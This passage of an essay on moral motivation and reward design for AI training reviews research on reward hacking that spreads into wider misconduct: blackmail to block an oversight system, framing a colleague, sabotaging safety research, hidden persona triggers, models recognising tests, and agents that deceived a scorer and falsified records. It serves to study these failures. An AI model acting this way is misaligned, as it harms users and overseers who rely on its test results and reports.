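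Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tried a helping task in which a boulder blocked another player's path and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player reached its goal. Agents with the additional network kept clearing the path after the caregiver left, while the others stopped. They compare this to the "warm glow" people get from giving. The comparison seems fair, but warm glow isn't altruism, and the agent was still receiving reward from an internal source. They add that if the caregiver had rewarded moving the boulder, the agent would have learned to treat moving boulders as the goal.

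The ordinary agents unlearned because they were still in training. If developers fix a language model's parameters when they release it, ending the reward does not change them. The model may keep helping for years without a score, but this would not show why it helps. So the experimenters' usual method of withdrawing the reward and watching works less well on a model than on a toddler. Since 2024, researchers have looked for other evidence in language models, including whether their answers depend on the morally relevant facts.

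### Whether there is a motive to crowd out

The woman cared about her neighbour before the points were introduced, so they could crowd out that concern. It is less clear that a pretrained model has any such concern. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers decoded moral categories from models' internal activity, and concludes that statistical learning may produce moral abstractions without explicit moral teaching. If those abstractions also affect what a model does, reinforcement learning could displace an existing concern.

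But a model can represent kindness without being disposed to it, just as a novelist can write a convincing villain without being cruel. The same review reports gaps between models' stated principles and their judgements of particular cases, and justifications that change with the apparent identity of the person asking. Perhaps pretraining leaves a model able to write as either a kind or a cruel character, with no settled motive of its own. Reinforcement learning would then be more like the points that first brought the man who had never helped anyone to the old man's door.

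Most explanations of human crowding out assume that people notice the reward, but a reward signal changes a model whether or not the model has any information about it. The signal could therefore displace an earlier tendency without any of the psychology in those explanations. Experiments on children don't show how often this happens. If the training text reveals that a grader is scoring the answers, something like framing might also occur.

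Developers have an advantage over psychologists because they can keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, give both versions the same requests, and compare their behaviour. Psychologists cannot compare the woman with a copy of herself who never heard of the points. Developers would still have to infer the motive from the behaviour.

### Whether a model can act for a moral reason

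Kant's shopkeeper charges a fair price without acting from duty. Sceptics make a similar complaint about AI. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarises their view that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons rather than merely in accordance with them. Others hold that a system with a sufficiently complex organisation could have these capacities.

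Keshet (2026) takes the sceptical side in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that a model does not choose an answer by drawing it at random from several. On this view, its outputs come from probabilities learned from data, and are neither guided by reasons nor owned as commitments. Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, a Kantian whose work is covered in the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, similarly argues that a system can imitate a moral agent without being one.

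In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) responds to the common doubt that an AI system could be a moral agent without being conscious. Moral agency requires action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and Semler argues that none of these requires conscious experience. For example, a woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich acts on the belief that Switzerland is a country, though there is nothing it feels like to hold that belief. Semler argues only that such agency is possible and does not claim that any existing system has it.

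Sekatskaya (2026), a functionalist, defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya argues that current reasoning models already respond to reasons in a weak sense, but that only later models with continuity over time and a stable personality would be capable of free intentional action. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that accountability depends on a sufficiently strong commitment to norms, and proposes conditions that researchers could test for.

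If functionalists are right, experiments can help show whether a model can deserve credit, but if Keshet is right, no score on a moral test would be enough. Much of the recent experimental work sets this dispute aside and studies moral competence. A *Nature* paper by Joshua May and co-authors, including researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes it from moral performance. Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). May doubts that current systems are competent but thinks future ones might be. This is hard to test partly because a model may reproduce patterns from its training data instead of reasoning about the case, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the facsimile problem.

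*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, attaching reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. An assistant that replaces the old man's bread without checking whether he has an allergy fails to recognise missing information, even if it writes well about autonomy.

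The most optimistic results come from Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026). An earlier benchmark had scored models' essays on moral dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers. On a sample of 100 cases, three leading models scored between 68 and 72 per cent. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists, these covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had listed. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's rule about generality, and that rewriting them raised the models' essay scores by 18.4 points on average.

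This is good evidence that models can identify moral considerations, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them, because a long checklist can include the important point among many others. One small model's checklists captured 86 per cent, a higher share than one leading model's did, but its essays scored only 54.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested how nine leading models act when put in charge of simulated decisions, such as whether to intervene in a chemical leak against instructions to wait for legal review. They worded each scenario in five ways, keeping every morally relevant fact and number the same, and also varied how serious the stakes were. They assessed whether each model chose consistently, without treating either choice as correct. No model was consistent across all three scenarios. In the worst case, rewording alone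 changed how often a model took an action by 99 percentage points.

These findings are compatible, since a model could list every consideration in the leak and still act according to the wording. Moral worth depends more on what the model acts on than on what it lists. If its decision flips between two descriptions of the same moral facts, those facts probably don't explain the decision. But the 99-point shift was the largest, not a typical one, and Isserow's selfish Don deserves credit for one compassionate rescue whatever he does the next day. Inconsistency is a reason to doubt that models generally act for moral reasons, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes do.

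Asking a model for its reasons may not help much. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined explanations from 13 models and found that they clustered in the top two stages of a six-stage scale of moral development, whereas most human adults reason at the fourth. The models may have learned this style of explanation from text, and it may have little connection to how they reach their answers.

If a model responds to the old man's need for food, it would be a mistake to deny it credit just because reinforcement learning produced that response. Parents praise children for sharing, and few people think this removes the moral worth of what those children do as adults. The model's credit depends on whether it now acts on his need or on the prospect of a score. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a moral philosopher defines an aligned agent as one that responds appropriately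 to the reasons that apply to it. A model trained entirely by reward could meet that definition if it can respond to reasons.

### Whether training could harm the model

Being able to deserve credit is different from being able to suffer harm. A baby can be harmed but can't act for moral reasons. A robot of the kind Semler describes might act for moral reasons while feeling nothing, and if so, it is doubtful whether anything could be bad for it.

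Many people think only a conscious being has interests. If they are right, training can harm a model only if the model is conscious, and Sekatskaya does not expect the dispute over whether it could be to end soon. Functionalists think a full account of what mental states do would leave nothing out, while their opponents think it would leave out experience. Philosophers also disagree about whether computation can produce experience or whether experience requires a living body, and functionalists disagree among themselves about how closely a system would have to resemble a human mind.

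Someone could instead hold that preferences are enough, even without feelings. Atiq's argument starts from people's considered preferences about which motives to have, so it would apply most naturally to a system with stable preferences of that kind. Libert and colleagues did not test for these, but a model whose decisions change with the wording is unlikely to have them. If a model has neither experiences nor preferences that matter morally, training cannot harm it, whatever tendencies it displaces. May thinks researchers still need to work out when, if ever, an AI system would acquire moral status.

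Even if a model could be harmed, it would be hard to show that training had made it worse off. The woman could compare her life afterwards with three years of unscored visits. Reinforcement learning helps to form whatever character a model has, so its case is closer to that of the child who has earned points for kindness since she was six. A model also cannot leave its training, but this compulsion takes away freedom only if there is someone who could have wanted to refuse.

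The old man has interests, whether or not the assistant does. An assistant that learned to please its grader may serve him well for months, then fail him when he asks something the grader would have got wrong.

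## How to design reward signals for AI systems that should act well unscored

Developers can score only a small part of what a model will ever do. They may have graded the old man's shopping assistant on a vast number of practice requests, but nobody grades it on remembering his allergies when he asks it for bread at home. If it behaves well only when it expects a grade, its test results are a poor guide to the help he will get.

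There are at least two ways training can lead an AI system to act badly when unscored. A faulty grader can reward a bad habit that then spreads to ungraded tasks. A model can also learn to recognise tests and behave better in them than elsewhere.

### A shortcut that spread

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses for its products. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose automatic tests had loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to use the loopholes also began to misbehave in quite different situations. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research on AI safety, although the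 training had never rewarded any of this. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with a publicly available model, Llama-3.3-70B. They deliberately made the tests wrong for 103 programming problems, so that an honest solution would usually fail, and the model's instructions mentioned the loopholes. Then they used ten measures to look for misconduct outside programming. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misconduct. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could get its role expanded by framing a human colleague.

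Misconduct rose at the point in training when the model began to cheat on the tests. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, so the cheating probably caused it. But Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of tasks, with about five runs per condition, and another AI model did all the judging.

In these experiments, a grader rewards bad conduct by mistake. They are not evidence that rewarding a model for real help makes it less helpful elsewhere, which would be the closest parallel to the finding about toddlers rewarded with cubes.

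### Permission to take the shortcut

MacDiarmid's team found that it could prevent most of the spread without preventing the cheating, by adding a line to the model's instructions during training that described the shortcut as acceptable. This technique, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable remedy they tried. Jose and Stastny used similar wording, including "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their models still cheated, but scored about the same on measures of misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny mention another replication, on other models, in which permission had no measurable benefit.

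The usual explanation is that a model learns to associate cheating with lying and other harm, because the people who cheat in much of its pretraining text also do these things. Training that makes cheating more likely may therefore strengthen everything the model associates with it. If the instructions permit the shortcut, a model that takes it is following instructions, so there is less misconduct for training to strengthen.

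This resembles how people respond when the same choice is described differently, as in the "Community Game" and the "Wall Street Game". It also resembles Bem's theory that people infer their motives from their circumstances. An employee whose manager has approved a shortcut can take it every day without concluding that she is dishonest.

The comparison between people and models is weaker once the fine or prompt that framed the behaviour is removed. Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the day-care centres withdrew the fine, apparently because they had learned how little lateness cost. By contrast, *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that exploited a loophole nearly every time under a training prompt that invited it, but hardly ever once the researchers removed the invitation.

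Unlike people, models also sometimes respond to a frame's wording rather than its meaning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples that would normally teach it to answer as Hitler when a request had a certain format. When trained without any inoculation, it gave his name as its own 31 per cent of the time. They then trained ten copies under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the copies almost never gave the name when the instruction was later removed, but the copies they analysed gave it nearly every time when it was restored. Several of these also gave it often under the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which hardly anyone would read as a request to adopt one.

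*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work that attributes part of the benefit of inoculation prompting to having any fixed prompt during training, regardless of its content. If so, the model's acceptance that cheating was allowed is at best part of the explanation. The prompt's meaning must still matter somewhat, because the paper also cites a finding that meaningless prompts work poorly.

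The main drawback of permission is that it can hide misconduct instead of removing it. A developer who tests the model without the training prompt will see good behaviour, but a user who happens to write something similar to that prompt may not. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misconduct when training was closer to real reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, the exact training prompt brought out misconduct in 11.6 per cent of answers, compared with 21.6 per cent after it trained on another model's answers. Harmless prompts with similar wording no longer brought out any. So the technique may be safer in practice than the Hitler example suggests, though some risk remains.

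Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite evidence that it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

Africa and Holmes propose replacing the English sentence with an invented word that no user can type. They teach the model what the word means, train on the bad examples under that word, and remove the word before release. In one test, a model had learned to give reckless advice about extreme sports under an English label. When someone typed the label, 32 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model trained with the invented word. The method also worked on reward hacking, but it failed on sycophancy and harassment, and one of the three models lost some of the good behaviour the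 training was meant to teach. Africa and Holmes accept that the method blocks access to the bad behaviour without deleting it. With full access to the model's parameters, they could bring back part of the behaviour in two of the three models.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

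The researchers summarised the results using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a model that correctly classifies 80 per cent of tests and 80 per cent of real use would get about 0.89. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the cases it takes for real use and never in those it takes for tests. Its developer will see misconduct in 1 per cent of tests, because the model mistakes a fifth of them for real use, while users will see it in 4 per cent of real cases. Even with this imperfect recognition of tests, the results would understate real misconduct by a factor of four.

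That calculation assumes that the model acts on the difference, which Li and colleagues did not measure. They asked each model to classify records, and a model that can do this when asked may never do so unprompted. There is some evidence that models do consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs of one kind of test. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent as it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models can also register the difference without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of six open models, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using only the model's internal activity.

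Evidence on whether behaviour changes is more mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models covertly broke rules less when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. This kind of result is the most worrying, because the good behaviour seems to depend partly on suspecting a test. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 per cent depending on whether they seemed to be observed. It also cites a finding that what models write about being in a test has limited effect on what they do.

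Models commonly recognise tests, but they seem to change their behaviour because of it less often. A small change could still matter if the act is rare and very harmful, since tests for such acts may catch only a few even in a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

### Agents preoccupied with a scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers.

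Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. They soon found an illegitimate way to produce the right answers. They expected the scorer to check how they had got them, so they put a great deal of work into deceiving it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check.

These agents come close to what Turner calls a reward optimizer, but their behaviour has other possible explanations. With no legitimate solution available, they may have treated passing the test as the task. Some also took part in experiments to gather information for the other agents, even though this risked failing their own tasks, which is odd for an agent that pursues only its own score.

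The investigation was also short, with three people spending six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long records, and they say these tools were often unreliable. The investigation covered what the agents did in a test, so it can't establish which part of their training made them so persistent.

### Correcting the grader

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding bad behaviour. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their programming tasks, cheating no longer earned the model any reward, and misconduct stayed low. The impossible tasks at OpenAI suggest that developers should check the tasks as carefully as the grader, because an agent can succeed at an impossible task only by cheating.

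The main burden of designing reward signals is the labour. Yu and colleagues describe designing rewards by hand as demanding and risky, since experts have to turn a vague aim into an exact formula. As models improve, they may also find loopholes that the experts missed. METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a cybersecurity task is possible.

A model trained on a few bad examples and many good ones can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested a model trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When someone told the model they were bored on a road trip, it never gave a misaligned answer, but when they said they were bored on a fishing trip, it gave one 8.7 per cent of the time. Adding good examples later didn't fully remove the problem either. A model that had learned to write insecure code appeared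 well behaved after training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, but it still misbehaved about 0.4 per cent of the time when a prompt resembled its earlier training.

### Teaching values and reasons

Developers can also teach a model what they want and why, hoping it will apply those reasons to cases no grader covered. Anthropic, for example, has published a constitution that describes the values and character it wants Claude to have, and uses it in training.

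Jose and Stastny tested a much smaller version of this idea. They wrote roughly 56,000 artificial articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and trained a model on them before any reinforcement learning. The training worked by every measure of belief they tried. The model described reward hacking favourably, maintained this view when challenged, and rated its own cheating favourably.

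Once this model learned to cheat, its misconduct was worse than that of models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others, where higher is worse. This is surprising if permission in a prompt prevents misconduct from spreading, because one would expect the same effect when a model has already absorbed the belief that cheating is allowed.

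Jose and Stastny then wrote documents claiming that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not seem to make. This time the training worked as intended, and models that learned to cheat also gave more consequence-based reasons when they answered ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and other wrongdoing.

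The experiment doesn't show that constitutions fail, since a large developer can train on far more material. Jose and Stastny also note that Anthropic's constitution uses the idea behind inoculation. But they cite work at OpenAI in which the benefits of similar documents often disappeared after further training or in more realistic tests. The approach can also mislead the people who use it. A developer who only asked Jose and Stastny's model about its beliefs would have thought the training had succeeded, much as a council might misjudge its residents if it only asked them whether they were kind.

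### Rewarding moral conduct directly

A developer could also add a moral score to the ordinary one. Yu and colleagues give a common formula for combining two rewards, which for this purpose could be written

r = λm + (1 − λ)s

where s is the score for the task, m is the moral score, and λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the developer gives to morality. In the research they survey, the added reward is usually a bonus for something like exploring unfamiliar situations. Researchers call it "intrinsic motivation", though it is as much a number from a formula as the other reward.

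Suppose the old man's assistant receives a sales score s, weighted 1 − λ, and a morality score, weighted λ. If it falsely tells him that only the expensive loaf is left, it scores 1 for the sale and −1 for the lie. If it tells the truth, it scores 0.4 for a cheaper sale and 0 for morality. The total reward is 1 − 2λ for lying and 0.4(1 − λ) for honesty, so training favours lying whenever λ is below 0.375.

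The developer might therefore set λ at 0.5, which makes honesty worth 0.2 and the lie worth nothing. But if the next customer wants a washing machine and the lie would score 3 for the sale, it scores 1 in total, and the system again does better by lying. The penalty has the same problem as the day-care fine, because lying is still worthwhile whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. A developer can avoid this by ruling out some acts whatever they would score, but then somebody has to define a lie precisely enough for a program to detect one.

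Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's boulder task suggests that the moral score should reward what happens to the person who needs help rather than the gesture that usually helps. In their grid, the program can always detect whether the other player has arrived, but it is much harder to measure whether an old man is better off after a conversation.

### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can show that reasoning to the grader or hide it. Dubiński and colleagues report that in MacDiarmid's experiments, the model's training included its reasoning, but the researchers removed the reasoning before grading the answer.

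The argument for hiding a model's reasoning from graders is that they reward what looks good to them. If they scored the reasoning, training would favour reasoning that looked acceptable, whether or not it matched what the model then did. Similarly, if a council gave points for kind entries in its visitors' diaries, it would soon get many kind entries but learn less from them about the visitors.

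Developers could lose the kind of evidence METR had in its investigation. The investigators had about 1,300 records that included the agents' private reasoning, which showed that agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their tasks. The same agents expected a scorer to read the records of what they did, and looked for ways to falsify them. About 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated contained some falsification, all of it minor.

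Hiding the reasoning also has a drawback, because a grader who sees only the answer can't mark down a model for trying to please the grader, even if the model wrote down that it was doing so. Hiding the reasoning doesn't make it honest either. Li and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a test without writing this down, so reasoning that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

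### Testing where no score seems likely

Developers can try to learn how a model behaves unscored by making tests that look like ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple check on whether tests look that way. The developer compared how often the model remarked that it was in a test during safety tests and during conversations with real users. The rates were similar for most of the safety tests, but not for a set that tried to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, so the developer has less reason to trust those results.

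The most realistic test material is what real people have written, but using it raises the same objection as secretly logging the woman's visits. Someone who asks an assistant about a lump in her breast may not want her conversation turned into a test question. Realistic tests also go out of date, since newer models are better at recognising them as tests.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes instead that developers label each piece of training feedback with the kind of evaluation that produced it, so that the model learns how behaviour should change as evaluation gets stricter. They can then ask the model for behaviour suited to a stricter evaluation than any they could run. The experiments so far are deliberately small. If the method worked, the old man's assistant would act at home as if an excellent grader were watching. He might be perfectly satisfied with that, though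 it is close to giving up on a system that acts well without thinking of a grader.

### The people who supply the data

Much of a model's training depends on people who write examples or rate answers, often for a small payment per task. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that the way developers reward these people makes the data worse. They describe a cycle in which payment weakens contributors' interest in the work, and platforms respond with more payment and tighter control. Contributors then look for the fastest way to finish, which increasingly means having a language model do the task.

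Platforms also divide the work into pieces that take a few seconds each. This helps them collect a lot of data quickly, but Santy and colleagues think it weakens people's interest in doing the work well. By contrast, Wikipedia and open-source software get excellent work from unpaid contributors. Santy and colleagues recommend designing tasks that people find worth doing, including games, and using payment sparingly, as a nudge.

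Santy and colleagues rely partly on the experiment by Lepper and his colleagues on children's drawing. The children who expected a certificate produced slightly worse drawings than the others and drew less afterwards. This is evidence about quality, which most research on crowding out neglects, but nursery school children's drawing isn't very comparable to paid work. The comparison with Wikipedia isn't very strong either, because volunteers there choose subjects they care about, and few people would rate 400 answers about refund policies for pleasure. Santy and colleagues also cite studies in which higher pay led to better work.

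Their argument therefore supports changing the tasks more than cutting the pay. Someone who rates answers to cover her rent would not become more conscientious if she earned less. She might if she had ten minutes for each answer instead of ten seconds, and could write "neither of these is right" when that was true. If she has to hurry, she may prefer whichever answer sounds more certain, and the old man's assistant will then learn from her ratings to sound certain about what is in his bread.
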